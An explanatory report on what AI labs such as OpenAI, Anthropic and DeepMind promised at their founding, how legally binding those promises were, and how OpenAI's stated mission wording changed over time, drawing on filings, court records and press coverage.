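# What AI labs promised at their founding and what they did later

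## What did AI labs promise at their founding, and how binding were the promises?

Several of the companies that now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems began with promises that technology companies do not usually make. Their founders promised to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', share their research, help a safer rival instead of racing it, or keep the technology away from certain uses. A founding commitment is a promise about purpose or conduct that a lab made at its founding, first funding or sale, or in the first public documents that defined it. Some founding commitments are in legal filings that a state official can enforce, while others appeared only on a web page.

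Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of these labs, in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 profile in 1843 magazine. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Its shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). Musk, who had left OpenAI by then, founded xAI in 2023. Its stated mission is to "understand the universe", which Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* quotes while attacking the whole industry's public-spirited language.

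### Why founders made promises

Many of these founders feared the technology they meant to build. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015), reporting on OpenAI's launch, noted that Musk had described AI as arguably the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. Anyone who holds that view needs to explain why they are starting an AI lab anyway, and a promise about how the lab will behave is part of that explanation.

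*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the lab's launch announcement, addressed researchers, donors and the public. It offered researchers, whom Google and other rich companies were also courting, a purpose: "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." It offered donors, who could expect no return on their money, research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and named funders who had committed $1 billion. It conceded to the public that human-level AI could do damage on a scale that is hard to imagine, and argued for a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". An announcement is better evidence of how founders wished to appear than of their private motives, but OpenAI did need something from each of these audiences.

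DeepMind's founders needed Google's computing power and cash, and negotiated for independence as part of the sale. Anthropic needed investors from early on, so it looked for a legal design that would commit it to safety and still let them profit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque thinks all of these arrangements rest on the idea that AI matters too much to be left to purely corporate incentives. But Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, also concludes that the labs choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal form. If that is right, the wording of a promise matters less than who can hold the lab to it.

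### The basic terms

Most of the promises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others define it differently, which matters for any promise that takes effect when AGI arrives or is close. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

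A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money, but it must spend that money on its stated purpose and may not pass it to private persons. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company names when it incorporates. OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both PBCs. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation.

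"Charter" has two meanings here. Lawyers use it for a certificate of incorporation, the filing that legally creates a company. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, and it is not part of the company's certificate.

### Who can change a promise, and who can complain

Ranked roughly from most to least legally binding, the labs' promises appear in certificates of incorporation, contracts, regulators' conditions, published policies, web pages and private assurances.

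OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated December 8, 2015, states that the company is "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. Any amendment to the certificate requires a vote of the nonprofit's members, but the directors are the only members, according to the bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry. The power to object lies mainly with state attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The extent of this duty is disputed. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) rejected the claim that it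 had breached what it called a "purported charitable trust".

A PBC's certificate names its public benefit, and the board and shareholders can amend it. Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed the company to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) compared copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware and found that later versions say "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. The change is small, and the newer wording arguably better suits a company worried about catastrophe, but it shows that even a purpose clause can be changed. Since the listing, Anthropic's seven co-founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, under the arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

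The people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue it for neglecting them. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe those people no duty on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders may sue over the balancing requirement, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion of stock. Going public therefore made it possible for far more of Anthropic's shareholders to sue. They would find it hard to win, because a director's informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* fairly describes PBC status as giving its board "legal latitude" to weigh the public benefit, which means directors may act on a promise but are seldom forced to.

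The parties to a contract can change it whenever they all agree, and as a rule only they can sue over a breach. DeepMind and Google reportedly signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, under which an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. 9to5Google relayed the account from 1843 magazine, which attributed the contract's existence to one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Outsiders have never read the contract, so they can't check whether it was followed. It was also weak because Google owned the other party after the sale.

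A regulator's condition is a term that a company accepts so that an official will not block its plans. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to any change in the for-profit company's mission. This requirement does not expressly give the attorney general a veto, and members of the public can only petition the attorney general to enforce the memorandum. Even so, a condition like this can be more binding than a contract or a certificate, because the person entitled to enforce it is a public official with no shares in the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*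 (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions won by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

Below this level, the company that made the promise can change it alone. A published policy sets rules for a company's own conduct and usually has a date and a version number. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023 to link more capable models to stronger safeguards. Staff, journalists and campaigners can complain of a breach, but the policy doesn't give them a right to sue. The OpenAI Charter also began as a published policy, but regulators later made part of it more binding. The California memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice went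 further and listed among OpenAI's commitments that the PBC would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

A statement on a web page is even weaker, since the owner can edit it without leaving a version history. OpenAI's 2015 announcement expressed the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording appears in the copy that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* and in the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). By June 2026, the phrase on OpenAI's own site ended with "as possible", without the word "safely", though the page was still dated December 11, 2015.

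Private assurances are the least binding promises. A founder tells a recruit or funder what the lab will and will not do, but puts nothing in writing. If the founder changes course, only the listener can object, with memory as the evidence. For instance, some early supporters of Anthropic believed that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities forward. No published text states this outright, so it is a perceived promise, but it may still have influenced people's careers and donations.

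### Promises, predictions, aspirations and plans

Much of what people remember as a promise was something looser. The OpenAI Charter is a good text to practise on, because OpenAI put four kinds of statement into a single page:

- In a promise the speaker accepts an obligation. "We commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" is one. It comes from the assist clause, the pledge to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first.
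- A prediction is a belief about the future. OpenAI wrote that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". The forecast can turn out wrong, but OpenAI cannot break it.
- An aspiration is a promise of effort at most: "we'll strive to lead" in areas close to the mission.
- A statement of present strategy describes what the company is doing now. "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research" left OpenAI free to do otherwise tomorrow.

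In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". ABC News quoted the line years later in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. This was a statement of plans, and changing a plan does not in itself break a promise. But OpenAI made the statement to the tax authority in support of a request, so a reader had more reason to rely on it than on a remark in an interview.

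Promises with strong legal force are not always strongly worded. The 2015 certificate has the highest legal rank of any OpenAI document from that time, yet on openness it commits the company only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Both "seek to" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI room to keep technology closed. The assist clause is firmly worded, but it was in a document that OpenAI could at first rewrite as it pleased. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but that did not make it legally binding, as Ortutay notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

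Other promises are so general that it is hard to know what would break them. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* makes this point about the "public interest", a standard that governments and AI companies endorse without agreeing on what it requires. "Benefit humanity" is similarly vague, and a lab can defend almost any product launch under it.

### Six verdicts on a promise

By December 2026 a founding commitment could have met any of six fates, and each takes different evidence to establish.

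| Verdict | What happened | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The lab did what the text required, without further compulsion | A dated act or record that matches the wording |
| Kept under outside pressure | The lab complied after regulators, courts, staff or campaigners pushed it | A record of the lab's contrary plan or delay, and of the pressure that came before the change |
| Reinterpreted | The words stand, but the lab applies them in a way that early readers would not have expected | The original wording, the lab's later reading of it, and conduct that fits only the later reading |
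| Dropped openly | The lab announced that the promise no longer applied | The announcement, or a revised text that marks the change |
| Dropped quietly | The lab removed or contradicted the promise without announcing it | Dated copies from before and after, or contrary conduct, and a search that turns up no announcement |
| Untested | The triggering situation has not clearly arisen | The wording of the trigger, set against the known facts |

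OpenAI kept its promise that the nonprofit would control its business, but did so under outside pressure. It first proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control, then dropped the proposal after what the Delaware Department of Justice called "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also met a smaller condition from the same negotiation, which gave it one year to add a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, but complains that nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a reasonable complaint about whether the condition required enough.

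"Dropped quietly" is the hardest verdict to prove because it depends on the absence of an announcement. For example, two independent copies establish that the original wording included "safely", but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the page alone when the word was removed or whether anyone meant anything by removing it.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether labs kept their promises, because the labs do not publish the information needed to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%. On securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero, though some of them may have had good security that they did not disclose.

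Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's commitment comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". A lab that has kept a promise while it was easy to keep has given only weak evidence of what it will do when keeping it becomes difficult.

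## What evidence shows what was originally promised?

A lab's promise may be in a legal filing, a deleted web page, a founder's email or somebody's memory. Filings are the most reliable evidence of wording and dates, but a poor guide to what founders told recruits and donors in private, which is often what people later feel misled about.

### Official filings and archived pages

Delaware keeps companies' certificates of incorporation and sells copies to anyone who asks. A certificate proves the exact wording of a company's purpose on a given date, but is much weaker evidence of who holds power in practice. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* uses a newly obtained copy to examine how far shareholders could override the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The certificate specified the votes needed to change the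 trust's powers but not who held the deciding shares, and the separate Trust Agreement was still secret. The author also admitted to lacking the background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

Nonprofits also leave tax records, because they must justify their tax exemption. OpenAI described its plans to the US tax authority, the IRS, in its 2016 application, and its annual returns include a description of its mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compiled an edit history of that description from the returns for 2016 to 2024, which are in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a public database. The IRS can use the description to judge whether an organization still deserves its exemption, so changing it matters more than changing a slogan. But the returns show only the year of a change, not who wanted it or why. Anthropic is not a nonprofit and does not have to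 file such returns, so Willison used its certificates of incorporation instead.

For web pages, the best evidence is a copy that an archiving service made at the time. Two dated copies with different wording prove that the page changed between those dates, but not exactly when. When Lévesque cites Google's 2018 AI principles, she links an archived copy next to the live address, so readers can check the wording even if Google later edits the page.

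### What Musk v. Altman added

Before Musk sued in 2024, outsiders knew about OpenAI's early years mainly from texts that OpenAI had written for outside readers. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. His lawsuit made public thousands of pages of internal documents, according to Calcalist's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*. They include founders' emails, notes of calls, and the personal journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. Witnesses testified under oath in pretrial depositions and again before a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The Verge (2026) kept a running list of the exhibits. One is an email exchange from June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch, in which Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for an AI lab.

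The founders did not write these papers for the public, so the papers are good evidence of what they were considering and when. They show, for example, that the founders were discussing a for-profit company by September 2017. Musk's lawyers accept that these discussions took place and cite his testimony as evidence. OpenAI announced a for-profit company in March 2019, according to its timeline of the dispute.

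The same papers are weaker evidence that anyone made a binding promise. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports an early ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called emails between the founders "highly suggestive" but considered it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) identified no decisive document, text message or contract. The judge said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed.

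Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict contains no finding about the founding promises. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", and Musk's lawyer said the evidence of a breach was "quite strong", but a verdict about timing supports neither claim.

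### Reading material that litigants chose

Each side in a lawsuit searches the other's papers for useful lines and publishes those. The judge then filters the material again, as Gonzalez Rogers did in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled on the parties' requests about what evidence the jury could hear. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the suit was partly performative, with Musk and Altman each trying to humiliate the other in public.

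OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) sets quotations from one of Musk's court filings beside longer passages from the same notes. According to the filing, Musk had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes of the call, Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something that is an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" but also a "B-corp or C-corp" ("B-corp" was the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation). The words omitted from the filing contradict the impression that Musk wanted OpenAI to stay purely a nonprofit.

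But OpenAI also overstates what the notes show. It claims that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a nonprofit controls a for-profit company. In the passage OpenAI printed, Musk says only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", not that it should control anything.

Other lines remain awkward for OpenAI even in the longer version. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers read this as a plan to conceal. OpenAI says that Musk was demanding such a commitment, and that Brockman and fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever declined to give it because they might not keep it. The sentence fits either reading. A few lines later Brockman predicted that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of hiding that they still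 wanted a for-profit, "just without him". Musk's filing omitted those last three words, which shift the focus of the accusation from the for-profit itself towards Musk's exclusion.

OpenAI's extracts are also a selection. One has a marked cut, and the commentary quotes sentences from the journal that do not appear in any of the printed passages. Only excerpts were public, so outsiders could not consult the original. In February 2026, according to Law360, authors and newspapers in a separate copyright case were demanding the journal, and OpenAI was fighting the demand, which it called a "severe invasion of privacy".

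A journal also differs from a record of decisions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026) reports that Brockman had to read entries aloud and described them as a stream of consciousness. An entry can prove that he had a thought on a certain day, but proving that OpenAI promised something also requires evidence that he or a colleague said it to somebody. News coverage often lacks that evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*, for instance, drew its "plot" from a court document circulating on X.

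Testimony under oath carries some weight because lying is a crime, but the witnesses in 2026 were recalling conversations from up to eleven years earlier, with billions of dollars at stake. Musk told the jury that he left after his co-founders would not give him a fair share of the equity, while Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control. Emails and notes from the time deserve more weight than either account.

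### How Anthropic's agreements became public

Anthropic's central agreements stayed private until it sold shares to the public. On October 7, 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, was still inferring that a Voting Agreement existed from references to it in the certificate. Outsiders could not say whether the agreement limited the trust's choice of directors. By late September, Reuters had seen a copy of Anthropic's draft prospectus, but ordinary readers had not. The Reuters story was reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

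US rules let a company submit drafts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) privately, but require it to publish them at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document for the sale, on October 26, and its *Announcements* page dates the start of the pitch to November 10. The S-1 came with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists five charter and bylaw documents, the trust agreement and an agreement with the founders among them. Within two days, Mowshowitz (2026) could report in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which earlier writers had only been able to guess.

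An S-1 is more reliable than a blog post because investors can sue over it much more easily. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the S-1 contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas an investor who sues for securities fraud over a blog post generally has to prove that the company knew the post was false or was reckless about it. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable for the S-1 unless they investigated with reasonable care. Changes to an S-1 are also documented. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, has its own date and can be compared with the original.

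The protection has limits. The SEC does not check that a prospectus is accurate, as Anthropic's cover page states. The law punishes false statements about the present, so a company that honestly states an intention and later abandons it has not necessarily misled anyone. Companies may also black out immaterial contract terms that they treat as confidential, and according to Rijo, Anthropic did this to prices and revenue targets in its commercial agreements. Mowshowitz found much of the text to be boilerplate, and thought Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. The S-1 is therefore strong evidence about who controlled Anthropic in 2026 but weak evidence about the founders' motives, and it cannot establish what they told people in 2021.

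### What is missing

Anthropic had to file its important contracts because it was selling shares to the public. No comparable event has exposed the terms on which Google bought DeepMind, because the founders sold to a single buyer and the ethics agreement stayed private. OpenAI is still unlisted, and even after its 2025 settlement with the attorneys general, outsiders find it hard to judge how well it is governed because, as the tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is "not required to make very much public".

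Interviews may be the only way to learn of private assurances. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz quotes journalists' account of a secret "handshake deal" in which Brockman and Sutskever accepted Altman as chief executive and he agreed to resign under certain conditions. A reporter can question several people and compare their answers, but readers cannot, especially when the sources are anonymous. Forum posts vary more in how easily readers can check them. AI Lab Watch's post about Anthropic relies on a certificate that others can order and check. A post that relays a conversation, such as the accounts of what the early investor Dustin Moskovitz remembered hearing from Anthropic, depends on memory and on the honesty of everyone who passed it along.

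OpenAI also made some witnesses afraid to speak. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees for life from criticizing the company, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or signed and then broke it, could lose equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

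In a statement printed in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. According to Gizmodo, Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, some of them signed by Altman. A leaked contract is excellent evidence of its terms. Altman's signature makes his denial harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he read the clause. The documents also don't contradict his claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity.

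Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement clauses that barred them from criticizing the company. Silence from former staff before then is therefore poor evidence that they thought OpenAI was keeping its promises.

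### Compilations and who made them

The best known of several collections of this material is The OpenAI Files, which two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released in June 2025. Tyler Johnston spent about a year collecting public information for it, according to Field, a reporter at The Verge. It draws on legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports, and Fortune (2025) noted that much of it was already public. Both groups were campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring at the time. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes OpenAI as "an unaccountable Big Tech giant".

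OpenAI has its own collection on the dispute with Musk, which it introduces by attributing his lawsuits to jealousy and regret. The independent writer Gwern maintains a long public index of reporting on OpenAI. All of these are useful for finding documents, but none is enough on its own, because a compiler who wants to prove a case has little reason to include a document that weakens it. The OpenAI Files also includes a picture of OpenAI's corporate structure that Field describes as the authors' "best guess", which others could easily cite as fact.

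### A working method

These five steps catch most of the errors described above.

1. **Find the earliest text.** Later summaries often project current wording backwards. Anthropic's page about its trust gives the company's purpose as the long-term benefit of humanity, and a reader who began there would miss the different purpose in the 2021 certificate.

2. **Date each change.** Note the last date on which the old wording appears and the first date of the new wording. Without further evidence, claim no more precision than that.

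3. **Separate wording from recollection.** Quote a text as a text. For a memory, record who remembers it, when they first said so, and whether they heard it themselves.

4. **Look for the lab's own explanation.** It separates "dropped openly" from "dropped quietly", and it shows how the lab now reads its promise, which may differ from how people read it at the time. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company judges its progress against its stated purpose, but using its own definition of success. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

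5. **Look for a witness with the opposite interest.** An admission counts for more than a boast. OpenAI itself published Brockman's line about Musk, "the true answer is that we want him out", which does its case no favors. Commentators can help in the same way. Mowshowitz often doubts Altman's candor, yet he found Altman's account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

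## How has OpenAI's stated mission changed?

OpenAI has stated its mission in several documents and has not revised them together. From 2018 to 2023, the mission in its Charter differed from the one in the nonprofit's tax returns. Many disputes about whether OpenAI changed its mission come from comparing one kind of document with another.

### The texts in order

In its certificate of incorporation, dated December 8, 2015, OpenAI gave its specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology that would "benefit the public". The purpose clause doesn't mention safety or humanity. Three days later, in its launch announcement, OpenAI set the grander goal of advancing digital intelligence for the good of "humanity as a whole", and said that it would be free of any need to earn a financial return.

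OpenAI used the same formula in its application for tax exemption, dated September 1, 2016, but was much more definite about openness. OpenAI told the IRS, according to ABC News, that sharing research with the public was "central to the mission", and that it would regularly publish results and release software under open-source licenses. The IRS granted the exemption that November.

OpenAI's current mission statement, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", comes from its April 2018 Charter. Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, used nearly the same words at a congressional hearing on April 18, 2018, but spoke of "powerful artificial intelligence" instead of AGI. OpenAI added the statement to the nonprofit's certificate on April 23, 2020, according to an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025). The first tax return to include it was the one for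 2024.

The table is based on the edit history that Willison compiled and lists tax returns by the year they cover. OpenAI files each return later, and the one for 2024 came out in November 2025.

| Date | Document | Phrase added | Phrase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 8, 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | "benefit the public"; "seek to open source technology" | First text |
| Dec. 11, 2015 | Launch announcement | "humanity as a whole"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; "as is possible safely" | First text |
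| Sept. 2016 | Tax-exemption application | Research "freely available to the public" | None |
| 2016 and 2017 | Tax returns | "help the world build safe AI technology"; "openly share our plans and capabilities" | First text |
| April 2018 | Charter | "artificial general intelligence"; "all of humanity"; "fiduciary duty" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is absent |
| 2018 | Tax return | None | "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
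| April 2020 | Amended certificate | "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | The 2015 statement of purpose |
| 2020 | Tax return | "OpenAI believes" | "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Tax return | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "responsibly deploy" | "help the world build"; "most likely to" |
| 2022 | Tax return | "safely" | None of substance |
| 2024 | Tax return | "artificial general intelligence"; "all of humanity" | "safely"; "safe AI technology"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; "widely and evenly distributed" |
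| Oct. 2025 | Restructuring documents | The same mission for the for-profit company | None |
| April 2026 | *Our principles* | Five new principles | The Charter's fiduciary duty and assist clause are absent |

The 2025 restructuring documents introduced no new mission. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the for-profit company to share the nonprofit's mission, as stated in the nonprofit's certificate.

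Neither OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation nor its launch announcement uses the term AGI, but official accounts now date the current mission statement to the founding. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote that OpenAI incorporated in 2015 "with its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's *Our structure* also places the mission statement directly after the founding date.

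### What happened to four phrases

OpenAI first described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in December 2015, and it kept the phrase in its tax returns through 2023. The phrase is not in the Charter, where OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources". OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, so for five years it told the tax authority that it had no need to generate a financial return while running a business to raise money. OpenAI says it created the subsidiary to scale up its research, so the phrase is hard to reconcile with the subsidiary even if the returns described only the nonprofit, which had no shareholders to pay.

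OpenAI promised to "openly share our plans and capabilities" in its tax returns for 2016 and 2017, but not in its return for 2018. By then it had warned in its Charter that it expected to publish less. It continued to tell the IRS through 2023 that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

Every version of the mission since the launch announcement has included "humanity". The 2020 tax return dropped "as a whole", and the Charter and the 2024 return added "all of", but these edits hardly affect the meaning. OpenAI's own role changed more. In 2016 it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", whereas from 2021 its stated mission was to build general-purpose AI itself. That was narrower than the Charter, which said OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". The 2024 return removed the inconsistency.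 Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that OpenAI still sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when its actual mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.

OpenAI's use of "safely" has been the most irregular. At launch, OpenAI used the word to qualify how widely AI should be distributed, but later removed it from the live page. The word appeared in the tax returns in 2022 and disappeared in 2024. A related phrase, "safe AI technology", was in every return from 2016 to 2023.

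### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

The Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of product safety.

OpenAI's 2024 return does not mention safety, but Gioino gets some details wrong. Gioino writes that every earlier filing included "safely", but the list in the article shows the word only for 2022 and 2023. The list also contains six wordings, which makes five changes. The link to the restructuring is also weak, because the wording without a safety term had been in the Charter since 2018 and in the certificate since 2020.

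OpenAI changed the wording of its mission on a tax form. That wording matters somewhat to the IRS, but changing it doesn't amend OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which the California memorandum uses to define the mission. The edit therefore did not release OpenAI's directors from any duty.

OpenAI had already explained the new sentence when it announced the restructuring. In the passage that Gioino quotes, it wrote that it had "rephrased our mission" and had planned to pursue it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and spreading the gains. It added that the goal was still to benefit humanity. In 2024, a spokesperson had similarly told the Associated Press that OpenAI's missions and goals had stayed constant while its methods evolved. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote of its "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". OpenAI did not explain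 in any of these statements why it added "safely" to its tax return in 2022 and removed it two years later.

Safety language remains in many other places. OpenAI's Charter commits it to "doing the research required to make AGI safe". Its public policy agenda of June 3 puts safety first among its priorities (OpenAI, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation writes on its website that building beneficial systems also means "preparing for the challenges advanced AI brings". The California memorandum matters more than any of these because it bars the for-profit company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general also interprets the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology".

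Ebrahim's argument about accountability is stronger. With no mention of safety in either mission, he told readers, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. But directors who wanted to release a risky model could still argue that humanity would benefit from having it sooner, and the mission sentence alone would not settle the matter. In its 2024 return, OpenAI removed a short public statement that people could have quoted when criticizing it, though this did not remove safety from its legal obligations.

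### The Charter and the 2026 principles

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published on April 26, repeated the mission sentence and set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work:

- **Democratization:** resisting the concentration of power, and leaving key decisions about AI to democratic processes and not only to the labs.
- **Empowerment:** giving users wide freedom to pursue their own goals with AI.
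- **Universal prosperity:** spreading AI's economic gains, partly by building enough infrastructure to make it cheap.
- **Resilience:** working with governments and other companies against risks such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks.
- **Adaptability:** changing OpenAI's positions as it learns more.

The post is about twice as long as the Charter but uses "AGI" only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. It mentions "humanity" once, compared with the Charter's four times, and Altman writes mostly of "people", "everyone" and "users". The post has no equivalent of the Charter's statement that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". That was one of the Charter's strongest claims, because a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first. Despite this omission, the nonprofit's directors still owe duties to the mission and to the public under the California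 memorandum.

OpenAI also commits itself to less in Altman's post than in the Charter. The Charter uses "commit" or "committed" five times, including once in the assist clause. Altman uses "committed" once, about "doing our part to make the future better than the past", a promise no one could show he had broken. His post has no assist clause, but in the closest passage he predicts periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This allows for a pause, but sets no trigger for one and doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop.

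Altman is more candid than the Charter about conflicts between principles. He can imagine periods in which OpenAI will "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which would presumably mean restricting what users can do to protect everyone else. The Charter acknowledged a different trade-off, between safety and publishing research. Altman also writes that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. He now calls OpenAI's nervousness in 2019 about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry".

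The Charter is still on OpenAI's website. It was there two months after Altman's post, and Not For Private Gain found it there again in September 2026 with the assist clause intact. Taking it down would breach the California memorandum. OpenAI still describes the Charter on that page as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission".

Altman does not mention the Charter or say that his principles replace it, but OpenAI increasingly presents them as its guiding text. In its June policy agenda, which also omits the Charter, OpenAI described its work as "guided by five core principles", and its *Public policy* page has a shortened version of the same five. Altman promises in the post to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but does not explain how the new principles relate to the old ones.

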